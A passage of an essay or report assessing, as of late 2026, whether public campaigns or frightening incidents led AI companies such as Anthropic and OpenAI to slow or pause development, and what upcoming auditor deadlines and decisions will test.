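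It is also unclear how much the campaigns contributed. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's pauses both followed incidents. Campaigners had prepared arguments and proposals that people could take up when something went wrong, and many of those who signed the July letter must have known them well. But the companies seem to have responded more to frightening evidence than to petitions. If so, their caution could fade during a year without incidents, as public alarm often does, and a worse incident could lead them to pause for much longer than six weeks.

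The strongest evidence of progress is that capable actors became more reluctant to build superintelligence. In 2023 no leading company would accept even a temporary pause at the request of others. By the end of 2026 the heads of four had said publicly that development was too fast, and two had accepted some delay even though no law held back their rivals. The steps toward a binding decision are a bill that has not passed and an accord that does not restrict anyone from building.

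The next few weeks will test some of these commitments. The companies are due to have outside auditors by 31 December, the new Congress meets in early January, and Anthropic must then decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If Anthropic extended the delay while its competitors carried on, that would be much better evidence of disinclination than anything a company has done so far.
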